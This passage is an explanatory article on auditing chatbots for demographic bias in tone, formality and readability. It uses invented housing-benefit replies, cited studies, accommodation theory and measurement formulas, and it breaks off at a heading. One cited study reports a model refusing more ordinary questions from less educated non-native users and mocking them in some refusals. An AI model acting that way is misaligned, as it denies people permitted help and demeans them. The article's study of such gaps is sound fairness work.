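# Auditing chatbots for demographic bias in tone and formality, before and after deployment

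## What an audit of a chatbot's treatment of its users measures

A demographic bias audit tests whether a chatbot's replies differ according to who the user is or seems to be. Most chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate replies. The auditor sends requests that are identical except for some sign of the user's sex, race, age, education or first language, and compares the replies. Some audits check whether the replies are correct. Others examine their tone, the attitude a reply conveys (warm, cold, confident, cautious, condescending), and their formality, how closely the wording follows the conventions of official or professional writing.

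Earlier research on fairness in algorithms mostly concerned people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants, defendants awaiting sentence and job candidates whose CVs a program screens. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of user names in ChatGPT, uses the term first-person fairness to mean fairness toward the person who is using the chatbot. The two kinds of fairness require different measurements. An auditor can count loan approvals in each group, but when someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter, the reply is a piece of writing with no approval to count. A housing office that used an LLM both to rank applicants and to answer their questions could pass one test and fail the other.

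In an invented example, a city runs a chatbot for people who claim housing benefit, a public payment toward rent. Two tenants ask it for the same thing. One writes, "My housing benefit has not arrived and my rent is now two weeks late. Is there any help I can apply for?" The other writes, "my housing benefit aint come an now my rents 2 weeks late, is there any help i can apply for".

The invented reply to the first tenant reads: "I'm sorry your payment is late. That must be a worry. You can apply for an emergency rent payment on the city's website. You'll need your tenancy agreement and a recent bank statement, and the city will decide within ten working days. It's a good idea to let your landlord know you have applied."

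The invented reply to the second reads: "You need to apply for an emergency rent payment on the city's website. You must provide your tenancy agreement and a recent bank statement. The city will decide within ten working days. Tell your landlord you have applied. Remember that it is your responsibility to pay rent on time."

Both tenants get the same accurate information about the payment, the documents and the deadline. But the first gets sympathy and a suggestion, while the second gets orders and a reproach for a delay that the benefit office caused.

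### Access, substance and interaction quality

A chatbot's replies can differ between users in access, substance and interaction quality. Access is whether the chatbot answers the question at all. Substance is the facts, options and decisions it gives. Interaction quality is how it treats the user when it does help, including its warmth, politeness, hedging, formality and readability. The two invented replies differ only in interaction quality. They would have differed in access if the city's chatbot had turned the second tenant away because it could not understand the message, and in substance if it had left out the emergency payment.

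Real models can show the same separation. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) put 30 career questions to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 70B, asking each question under eight stated identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more in its replies to younger men than to older women born in the United States. The paper illustrates such a gap by contrasting "You should take the lead on visible projects" with "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities". The absence of refusals is the firmer result, because the team compared 28 pairs of identities on several measures without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the gaps could be chance. The team calls its findings exploratory.

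All three can also go wrong together. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On questions built around common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, against 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude Opus's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Newer models have since replaced these, and the researchers concede that their biographies relied on caricature, which may have inflated the effects.

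The three categories sometimes overlap. "You can apply" and "you may be able to apply" differ in confidence, which belongs to tone, but a claimant could reasonably read the second as a statement about eligibility, which is substance. A reply too dense for its reader technically provides access, but the reader can't use it. Before testing, an auditor has to decide how to count such cases.

### What produces a reply, and who controls it

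A difference of this kind may come from one of several parts of the service, which different organisations control. The provider trains and serves the model. The deployer, such as a city, builds a service on it. In GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the British government's published guidance, the provider is Anthropic and the deployer is the Government Digital Service.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the chatbot handles a question. A filter first blocks inappropriate questions, and a router then separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer. A search finds GOV.UK passages that match the question in meaning. The model writes a reply from those passages, following the deployer's instructions to rely only on official guidance and keep to the government's house style. A second filter checks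 the reply. The deployer designed every part of this process except the model.

A chatbot's standing instructions are called the system prompt. Users normally do not see them, and the model gives them priority over the user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how the provider writes a first layer of instructions and the deployer adds another, with each seeing only its own. The team also gave six commercial models the same demographic fact in either the system prompt or the user's message, then had them describe various groups of people. The descriptions showed more bias when the fact was in the system prompt. Describing a group is a different task from answering one of its members, so the result does not predict how a benefits chatbot would address a tenant. But it is a good reason to audit the finished service with the deployer's instructions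 in place, because a test of the model alone could miss any bias they add.

Retrieval, the search for documents, can change the substance of a reply before the model writes anything. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote thousands of test questions to make them less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical, while keeping the correct answer the same, and measured how well two search systems still found passages containing that answer. Typing errors cut the success rate by 18.5% on average, and machine-translating the questions into another language and back, which garbles grammar, cut it by 19.6%. Polite wording cut it by only 6.5%. The largest fall, 40%, came from informal wording with one search system on one set of questions. Some of that fall may be due to added length, because the informal versions were on average almost 14 tokens (words or pieces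 of words) longer than the originals. The Government Digital Service reports that its own search handles varied phrasing well, apart from some edge cases. If the second tenant did receive worse information for this reason, the city would have to fix its search, because making the model more polite would not help.

A chatbot's memory can carry clues to the user's demographic group from one question to the next. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues wrote, often because the user had mentioned it in an earlier conversation. GOV.UK Chat uses a person's previous messages to interpret new ones until the person clears them, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The deployer decides whether a service remembers anything, and the user may be able to delete what it has stored.

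Finally, two replies can differ by chance. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and usually draws among them at random, so the same question sent twice can produce different replies. Providers often let the deployer reduce this randomness. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for projects in "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If men and women each get either reading half the time, then in a quarter of randomly matched pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype even though names have had no effect. In another quarter the reverse will happen. The two replies about late rent may also differ only by chance. To find out, an auditor would have to send both messages many times, along with many others like them, and check whether the reproach appears more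 often in replies to one version than the other.

### Demographic cues and counterfactual pairs

A chatbot can infer a user's demographic group only from cues, which are anything in the conversation that suggests that group. Here, a cue is explicit if the user states their group or a name suggests it, and implicit if it lies in the way the user writes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) classes names as implicit instead. It compares four common cues, each of which also conveys information other than the user's group.

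| Cue | Invented example for the housing chatbot | What else can change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "I'm a 68-year-old woman" | Little, but the situation is less realistic |
| Name | A stored note of the user's first name | Social class, which names also suggest |
| Earlier conversation | Past questions about a hobby or a local festival | Topic and length |
| Dialect or grammar | "my housing benefit aint come" | The wording of the request itself, including its formality |

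Auditors build counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that make the same request and differ only in a demographic cue. Any difference in the replies beyond random variation must then come from the cue. Researchers use the same logic in field experiments when they send employers matching job applications under different names. Such pairs are easy to build with explicit cues. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" in front of an otherwise identical request.

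Implicit cues take more work to write but make the test more realistic. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations written for 50 scenarios, each with five exchanges. In one version, every user message contains a hint such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and in the other, a neutral phrase replaces it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) notes that such hints are present in any conversation that goes beyond its first message, whereas few people open by announcing their race.

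However, showing that a cue changes a chatbot's replies does not establish that the chatbot is responding to the group the cue signals. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, signalling race and gender through different cues. For race, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group did better in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. When asked to guess the user's race, OLMo 2 never inferred a Black user from messages in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Yet the dialect produced larger disparities in OLMo 2's advice than in the advice of either of the other models. Wording can therefore change a reply without the model identifying any group. The study did not measure tone, because it allowed only yes-or-no answers and numbers.

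The second tenant's message has the same difficulty. The tenant might speak a regional dialect, have learned English as an adult, have left school early, or be typing in a hurry on a phone, and a reproach from the chatbot may feel much the same in each case. If the chatbot regularly reproaches people for messages like this, the audit has found something about how it responds to informal, non-standard English. Which groups this burdens depends on who writes to the city that way, which the pair of messages can't show.

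### Why public services are a special case

Someone who dislikes the manner of a commercial chatbot can try another, but a tenant can't claim housing benefit from a different city. The tenant may be able to phone instead, so the quality of the telephone line matters. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied the chatbot of Atlanta's 311 service, which takes reports of potholes, leaks and other non-emergency problems. They found that its success depended heavily on how residents phrased a request. One resident, who wanted the current procedure for a business licence and got a link to general information, gave up and phoned. The chatbot matched keywords rather than using an LLM, and it handled under 3% of 311 requests, so most residents were using other channels anyway. Those who tried the chatbot and then turned to another channel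 had to make their request again.

The stakes are also different when users ask about entitlements. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, on topics including tax, benefits and visas. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law forbids except in rare circumstances. By January 2026 the city's new mayor planned to shut the chatbot down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). A bias audit might well have missed that error, because comparing paired replies reveals no difference when both users get the same wrong answer, so a chatbot needs an accuracy check as well.

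Public bodies often also have legal duties of equal treatment, such as the equality duty on British public authorities, which ordinary quality testing does not necessarily cover. The Government Digital Service lists six criteria for GOV.UK Chat: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they are relevant and given when they should be, whether they are accurate, whether they are complete, whether performance is consistent, and whether the content could embarrass the government. These criteria deal mainly with access and substance, and none involves comparing groups of users.

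## When a difference in tone is harmful and when it is not

Suppose the city compares groups and finds that tenants who write informally get blunter replies. That alone does not show that the chatbot has wronged anyone, because people routinely adjust their style to their listeners, who often like it. To judge the difference, the auditor needs to know when such adjustments do harm and what a public service owes its users.

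### How people adjust their style to one another

The main theory of these adjustments is Communication Accommodation Theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) describes several things a speaker can do. Convergence means becoming more like the other person in accent, speed, word choice or formality. At the Watergate hearings in 1973, for example, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, matched his formality to that of four of the senators questioning him. Divergence means stressing the difference. Maintenance means keeping one's own style whatever the other person does, as a chatbot does when it answers everybody in the same official English.

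In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe an experiment on divergence with people who were learning Welsh and cared strongly about being Welsh. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions in a language laboratory. After he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", they answered in broader Welsh accents than before, and some used Welsh words in their replies.

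Listeners generally think better of speakers who converge, but people expect the less powerful person to do it. When the more powerful person converges, which the theory calls downward convergence, it can seem condescending, as when a professor switches to colloquial language with students. It can also succeed, as it did when Emperor Hirohito toured Japan after its defeat in 1945. He spoke in a gentle, informal style, and the public warmly approved. A city's chatbot represents a body that decides whether a tenant gets money, so if it copied the tenant's "aint", the tenant could take that as friendliness or as mockery.

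What a speaker does, what the speaker intends and what the listener perceives can all differ. Giles and Ogay describe a former norm in Spain that Catalans spoke Catalan only with other Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried speaking Catalan often got an answer in Castilian. The Catalans were formally converging toward their listeners' language, but the Castilian speakers felt rebuffed. An auditor who only counted matching words would have recorded this as accommodation.

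Speakers also adjust their speech to a listener they have partly imagined. Giles and colleagues describe studies in which two people of different status sounded alike at first but less alike as they talked, because each shifted toward the accent and speed they expected from someone of the other's status. Over-accommodation is the theory's term for an adjustment that goes too far or follows a stereotype.

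The standard example is elderspeak, the simplified, sing-song way many people speak to older people. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) lists its features: slow speech, high pitch, short sentences, pet names, tag questions, and "we" where the speaker means "you". A carer helping someone to dress might say "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" Carers usually mean to be warm or clear, but in several studies older people called elderspeak patronising and controlling. One study of people with dementia found that it doubled their likelihood of resisting care.

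García nevertheless argues against rejecting elderspeak entirely. Shorter, simpler sentences helped older listeners follow directions, and some listeners found even the exaggerated intonation supportive. García attributes the condescension to several cues acting together, so a short sentence that helps in a normal voice becomes insulting in a baby-talk voice. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found that studies disagree on whether elderspeak helps comprehension, partly because they define it differently. Most of the research García discusses concerns speech. A written reply has no pitch, but it can still contain "dear" and "won't we?". García's advice to adjust to a person's actual abilities, not their age, also applies to a chatbot that knows only that a user is 68.

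Applying the theory to a machine requires some care. People converge on each other's style largely to win approval and to be understood, and listeners judge a speaker partly by what they think the speaker's motives are. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found that Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models often converged on a dialogue's style more than people did, but they suspect that the mechanism is very different. The theory is useful to an auditor for its account of how recipients react, although the evidence for that account comes from conversations between people.

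*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to define three errors a chatbot can make with dialect: failing to match a user's dialect, using more of it than the user does, and imposing dialect on someone who wrote in Standard English. Avoiding one error can cause another. When the team trained a small model on added examples that rewarded matching, the model began using dialect in replies to Standard English users. In at least one training run, its replies to speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, used the trained features at more than nine times the users' own rate.

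### What kind of harm a gap does

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation. A harm of allocation occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A harm of representation occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. If the city's chatbot regularly reproaches one group of tenants about their rent, it causes a harm of representation. If the reproach also discourages some of them from applying for the emergency payment, it causes a harm of allocation as well.

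An auditor who claims that people lost payments has to measure those losses, and researchers have often skipped that step. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology. About 21% gave harms of allocation as a reason for the work, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce such harms. Another 16% gave vague reasons or none. Even papers with clear aims often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, in what way and to whom.

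The survey covers papers only up to May 2020, and just 17 of them dealt with language modelling or dialogue, so it does not describe today's chatbot audits. Its criticism still applies to any audit that only reports warmer replies to women. The extra warmth could be kind or condescending to women, and it could slight men. The result has no clear use until the auditor specifies which of these it shows and why it matters.

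Blodgett and colleagues also argue that harms of representation count in their own right, even when nobody loses a job because of them. Beliefs about a way of speaking easily become beliefs about the people who speak that way, which helps keep social hierarchies in place. This argument matters for audits of tone because many differences in tone will never change who gets a payment. But it does not establish how large a gap in warmth must be before it demeans anybody.

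### What equal treatment requires

Auditors can agree on the facts about a difference in tone and still disagree about whether it is a fault, because they hold different views of equal treatment.

The strictest view is that every user should get the same style. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) consulted the City of Amsterdam's advisers on choosing language models, and the advisers leaned towards this view. Six of the seven who answered a questionnaire gave inclusion the highest score, and in discussion the advisory board expected a model to respond consistently whatever a user's gender, religion or origin. The 429 users of the city's internal chat assistant who answered a similar survey put inclusion much lower.

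The best argument for a single style is that a chatbot usually has to guess who it is talking to. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 people in the United States about automatic reply suggestions for messages. Those who wanted the same suggestions for everyone pointed out that a name does not show how a person grew up, and that even a correct guess can feel like an "invasion of privacy". With a single style, a public body also doesn't have to explain why one claimant got a friendlier reply than another.

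But a uniform style still favors people who grew up with standard English, because they get replies in their own variety while everyone else has to adapt. A city can reduce this burden by writing plainly for everyone, which doesn't require it to guess who reads badly. Amsterdam's experts and users also wanted models to simplify official text so that residents could understand it whatever their level of literacy.

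On a more permissive view, style can vary as long as the help is equally good and leads to equally good results. People also vary their style in conversation, and the right style seems to depend on the message. In Lucy and colleagues' tests of informal writing, participants judged informal replies unusable in 9.5% of cases when the incoming message was casual and in 28.6% when it was less casual. The tests used older tools that suggested short replies, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

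This view also avoids counting every difference as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as unfair. They also wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups and half to treat them alike. One question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear at work. The shop may refuse a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for a hijab.

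Two scores summarise the answers. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between groups, N the number that call for a distinction, and F the number on which it draws a distinction where it should treat the groups alike. Then:

- difference awareness = A / N
- contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

Random guessing gives one third on both new scores. In tests in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new scores. Telling the models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness further. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

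These questions are about groups, many of them specific to the United States, so the scores do not measure tone toward users. The scores are still relevant to the remedy. If a city tried to close a gap in tone by telling its chatbot to ignore age, the chatbot might leave out a payment that only pensioners can claim.

The permissive view is weak because it depends on what "quality" means. The two tenants in the housing example got the same facts, so if quality means only facts, the reproach is acceptable under this view. But anyone who accepts that representation matters in itself has to count respect as part of quality.

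The remaining view is that style should follow what the user needs or has chosen. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations in which a system might use African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English. For each one, participants could choose mainstream English always, AAE always, automatic matching, a setting that the user controls, or no preference. Most choices were for mainstream English or the user-controlled setting. Participants preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

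Poor imitation does not fully explain this caution. The team also had 228 Black Americans rate AAE written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral alongside genuine examples. On average, they rated the models' text at least as authentic as the genuine examples and did not find it mocking, though they leaned slightly toward calling Llama's continuations of social media posts mocking. The participants came from an online panel and most had been to college, so other speakers may feel differently.

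Letting users choose a style has limits, because someone must still set the default for those who never change the settings. The users who most need plain language may also be the least likely to find the option. Inferring their need instead brings back guesswork and the risk of over-accommodation.

The reproach about late rent is wrong under all three views, provided that quality includes respect. Simply answering casual messages casually is a fault under the strictest view and acceptable under the permissive one. If style should follow need or choice, it depends on whether the user wanted a casual reply.

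### Five questions for sorting a gap

To apply any of these views, an auditor needs certain facts about the gap, which can be found by asking five questions. The questions combine accommodation theory with the arguments about harm and equal treatment. They are a working aid with no official standing, and discrimination law has its own tests.

1. Is the gap larger than the system's random variation?
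2. Does it follow the group cue after the auditor has accounted for the request's content and style?
3. Does it lower accuracy, options or respect?
4. Does it consistently disadvantage one group?
5. Did the user ask for it?

The auditor first checks whether random variation could explain the difference, because if it could, the inquiry can end there. Chance could easily explain a reproach appearing in 3 of 100 replies to the formal message and 4 of 100 replies to the informal one. If the counts were 3 and 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the auditor would need to look for another.

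To account for style, the auditor needs comparison messages. Kou and colleagues wrote each request in six varieties of English, and also in formal and informal Standard English. With such a set, the auditor can check whether slang and missing capitals alone cause the bluntness. If they do, the chatbot is reacting to informality and not specifically to dialect.

Auditors can check accuracy and options against a list of the facts that a good reply should contain. Human judges should assess respect, preferably judges from the group concerned, as in Sandoval and colleagues' ratings of mocking and offensive text. A difference is consistent if the same group gets worse replies across many requests and more than one kind of cue. A single kind of cue is not enough because different cues can lead to opposite conclusions, as Tonneau and colleagues found.

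A user's request justifies only the change the user asked for. For example, a request for simple words justifies simpler wording but not leaving out a deadline.

If a real gap in tone makes answers less accurate, gives users fewer options or shows them less respect, the service has a fault, whoever is affected. The auditor then uses the questions about the cue and about consistency to decide whether to call it demographic bias. A gap that doesn't reduce accuracy, options or respect is harmless if the user asked for the style. If the user didn't ask, whether it is harmful depends on the auditor's view of equal treatment.

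### Four cases

The cases below are invented, and each assumes a gap well beyond random variation.

| Case | Follows the group cue? | What it lowers | Consistent disadvantage? | Requested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproach about late rent | Only through informal writing | Respect | Yes, for informal writers | No | Harmful |
| Plainer benefits reply with every fact kept | Yes, signs of a second language | Nothing | No | No | Probably harmless |
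| Plainer job application | Yes, dialect | The applicant's chances | Yes | No | Harmful |
| Reply in AAE to a user who wrote in it | Yes, dialect | Depends on the user | Unclear | No | No clear answer |

In the rent case, the comparison messages show that informal writing in any dialect triggers the reproach. The city should remove the reproach without waiting to learn who writes informally. But to call it bias against a demographic group, the auditor would need evidence about which residents send informal messages.

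The plainer benefits reply goes to a tenant whose grammar suggests that English is a second language. Its sentences are shorter, but it still includes the documents, the deadline and the right to appeal. García's evidence on short sentences gives some reason to expect this to help, though it concerns older listeners. The auditor should check every fact, because simplifying a text often means cutting its exceptions, and a reply that omits the right to appeal leaves the tenant with fewer options. A fluent speaker who typed in a hurry might also feel talked down to by the plain reply. The city could avoid that by sending everyone the plain version, with a link to the details.

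Plain language can harm a user who is applying for a job. Suppose two users ask for a covering letter for the same clerical post, and the one who wrote in AAE gets a simpler, more casual letter. The chatbot has converged toward the user's style when it should have written for the employer, who will read the letter. The likely harm is one of allocation, which the auditor has to test, for example by having recruiters rate the letters without knowing who requested them. Participants in Sandoval and colleagues' survey preferred mainstream English for email, which suggests that many users would not have chosen the casual version.

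It is harder to judge whether the reply in African American English (AAE) is harmful, because a user might find it friendly, presumptuous or insulting. The survey results support offering users a choice more than they support making either variety the default. In a formal setting such as a benefits office, mainstream English with an option to switch fits most of the preferences respondents stated. The city could use these preferences to decide what to do next, but they would not show whether the unrequested AAE replies had harmed anyone.

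### Where the questions give no clear answer

Dialect makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot is responding to a user's writing style or to their demographic group, because the wording is itself the cue to the group. An auditor who adjusts for every difference in wording will therefore remove the effect being tested. Comparing dialect prompts with prompts in informal Standard English helps, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the style from the effect of the group associated with it.

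Members of a group may also disagree about what is respectful. In Lucy and colleagues' study, about as many participants said that replies should always adapt to a user's dialect as said they never should. The 14 participants who spoke African American English were more favourable to adapting, but that is too few people to support a conclusion. An average rating can hide such a split, so an auditor should report the spread of ratings.

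Some gaps bring both gains and losses. If older users get warmer replies that contain fewer options, the loss of options is a fault. But the five questions don't settle how much warmth would make up for a less confident tone, so the service has to make that judgement and give its reasons.

These questions apply only where an audit has found a gap. Kou and colleagues traced training in ten series of open models and found that it consistently made replies to informal writers more standard. Yet one training step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singlish. An audit that compares only finished replies could miss that preference, and it is an open question whether the preference harms anyone before it shows in a reply.

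## How tone and formality are measured

To find out whether informal writers get colder replies, an auditor has to score hundreds of replies. Counting words is easy to do and repeat. Trained classifiers and LLM judges can detect more of what a reader would notice, but they make their own errors, so human readers need to check them. The two invented replies about late rent are a good test of each method because hardly anyone would miss the difference between "That must be a worry" and "Remember that it is your responsibility to pay rent on time".

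### Word lists

The simplest instrument is a list of words that usually signal a certain tone. A program counts how often they appear in a reply and adjusts for its length:

rate = 100 × (matches with the list) / (words in the reply)

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used three predefined lists. The hedging list has 18 expressions of uncertainty, including "might", "may", "could", "perhaps" and "it depends". The politeness list has 12 entries, such as "please", "thank you" and "appreciate", and the negative-tone list has 15, such as "cannot", "unlikely" and "risk".

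The sympathetic reply has 54 words and the reproachful one has 49. Neither contains any of the words just quoted, so both score zero on those words for hedging, politeness and negative tone. In texts this short, one match changes the rate a lot. Changing "You can apply" to "You could apply" in the sympathetic reply would raise its hedging rate from 0 to 1.9 per 100 words.

Published averages can also depend on very few words. The paper describes its scores as rates per 100 words, but its hedging averages are all multiples of 1/30, as they would be if the scores were counts per reply averaged over 30 replies. If so, GPT-4's scores of 0.40 for older women born in the United States and 0.73 for younger men born there represent 12 hedges for the women and 22 for the men, in 30 replies of about 150 words per group.

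Word lists also ignore context. A program that ignores capital letters, as this one did, counts "may" as a hedge in both "You may bring a friend", which gives permission, and "Payments restart on 4 May", which gives a date. "You are not at risk of losing your home" counts as negative. If the reproach began with "Please remember", the reproachful reply would score 2.0 for politeness and the sympathetic reply would still score zero.

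Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, used word counts to measure how forcefully a text directs its reader, which measures of positive and negative wording miss. The study concerned climate messages that models wrote for particular age groups and sexes, but its measure of certainty works on any text:

certainty = (C − H) / (C + H)

Here C is the number of words such as "will" and "must", and H is the number of hedges such as "might" and "could". Both replies about rent score 1, the maximum, because each contains "must" and "will" but no hedges. But "must" expresses a guess about the tenant's feelings in "That must be a worry" and an order in "You must provide your tenancy agreement".

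Islam also counts imperatives, and the replies do differ here. The reproachful reply has two, "Tell" and "Remember", and the sympathetic one has none. An imperative isn't necessarily rude, though. "Tell your landlord you have applied" is clear advice, and many plain-language writers would prefer it to the longer sentence in the sympathetic reply.

### Sentiment scores

Sentiment tools estimate how positive or negative a text is. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used VADER, which Clayton Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014 for social media posts. It starts from a list of words that people have rated from very negative to very positive. The program adjusts these ratings for neighbouring words such as "not" and "very", adds them up to get a total x, and converts the total to a score between −1 and 1:

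compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

The conversion compresses strong scores. A total of 4 gives 0.72, but a total of 8 gives only 0.90. Scores for long, encouraging replies therefore cluster near the top of the scale, where real differences between replies are hard to detect.

A text's sentiment is different from its attitude to the reader. VADER's word list rates "sorry" and "worry" as negative, so using them to express sympathy lowers a sympathetic reply's score. It rates "dear" as positive, so a reply in elderspeak, such as "Don't you worry, dear, we'll soon have that form filled in, won't we?", would probably score well, although many older people would find it patronising.

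### The Heylighen-Dewaele formality score

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele based their measure of formality on how much a text depends on its context. "She'll do it there tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows who, what and where, while an official letter normally spells these out. Self-contained writing tends to use more nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and context-dependent language more pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, combined them as follows:

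F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is the percentage of all words that belong to that word class. In the Dutch data, women's speech scored 38.7, men's speech 41.6, novels 52.5, scientific writing 65.7 and newspapers 68.1.

Scoring the replies by hand requires some decisions about grammar. If "I'm" counts as two words and "your" as a pronoun, the sympathetic reply has 57 words. Of these, 30 belong to the classes that raise the score and 24 to those that lower it, which gives:

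F = (100 × (30 − 24) / 57 + 100) / 2 = 55.3

The reproachful reply has 26 words that raise the score and 19 that lower it, out of 49, so it scores 57.1. The 1.9-point gap means little, because replacing one pronoun with a noun in that reply would change its score by 2.0.

Heylighen and Dewaele (2002) warned in *Variation in the contextuality of language* that a sample "would probably need to contain a few hundred words", as quoted in the documentation for *formality*, a software tool that calculates the score. An auditor can get a steadier figure by averaging over many replies. The tool leaves conjunctions and other uncounted words out of the total, which changes the two scores to 55.6 and 57.8, so the auditor should state which version of the formula they used.

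Even a reliable formality score would not measure courtesy. An insulting official letter can be highly formal, and sympathetic messages often score lower because they use many pronouns and verbs.

### Readability formulas

Readability formulas use the length of words and sentences to estimate how hard a text is to read. A higher score on Rudolf Flesch's reading ease scale means an easier text, and 60 to 70 is usually described as plain English. The Flesch-Kincaid formula converts the same measurements to a US school grade.

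reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Each reply has five sentences. The sympathetic reply has 78 syllables, which gives a reading ease of 73.7 and a grade level of 5.7. The reproachful reply has 76 syllables in fewer words, so its reading ease is 65.7 and its grade level is 6.5. Much of the difference comes from one long word, "responsibility". If the sentence containing it read "Remember that you have to pay rent on time", the grade level would fall to 5.4, below that of the sympathetic reply, but the reply would still reproach the tenant.

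The grade levels are based on tests of 531 enlisted members of the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave them 18 passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing and asked them to fill in the gaps. They assigned a passage a given grade if half the people who read at that grade could correctly fill at least 35% of its gaps. They presented the formula as specifically for Navy use. The test doesn't show how well the formula predicts difficulty for someone who learned English as an adult and is reading about housing benefit.

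Different formulas can also give the same text different grades. One of the Navy passages, on heating metal before welding, scored grade 20.3 on one older formula and 15.9 on another. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, says in *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* that the formulas cannot show whether readers know the words or whether the sentences are clear. The agency still considers them useful for flagging text that is too hard. It adds that people usually read three to five grades below the last grade they completed, so a tenant who left school after tenth grade might read at grade 5 to 7, about the level of both replies.

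Formatting can cause larger errors than wording. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* notes that the formulas measure sentences from one full stop to the next, so they treat a bulleted list as a long sentence even though lists help readers. If the city's chatbot formatted the reproachful reply as five bullet points without full stops, a program could count one sentence of 49 words and report a grade level of 21.8 instead of 6.5. Chatbots often use bullet points, and if one group of users gets more of them, an auditor who doesn't clean up the text first may report a difference in reading difficulty that comes only from punctuation.

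### What the counts miss

| Measure | Sympathetic reply | Reproachful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words (the five quoted examples) | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Imperatives | 0 | 2 |
| Formality (F) | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Reading ease | 73.7 | 65.7 |
| Grade level | 5.7 | 6.5 |

From these numbers alone, an auditor would conclude that the reproachful reply is a little more formal, slightly harder to read and more direct. Many respectful official letters also fit that description. The auditor couldn't tell from any of these measures that the city is blaming the tenant for a delay the city caused, because that depends on the facts of the case and not on any particular word.

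The auditor could add a list of suspicious phrases, such as "your responsibility" or "as I already explained", but the list would miss reproaches worded differently. If the program looked only for "responsibility", it would also flag innocent sentences such as "It is your landlord's responsibility to repair the boiler". Counts are more useful for tracking one well-defined feature, such as apologies, across thousands of replies than for deciding whether a reply is condescending.

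### Trained classifiers

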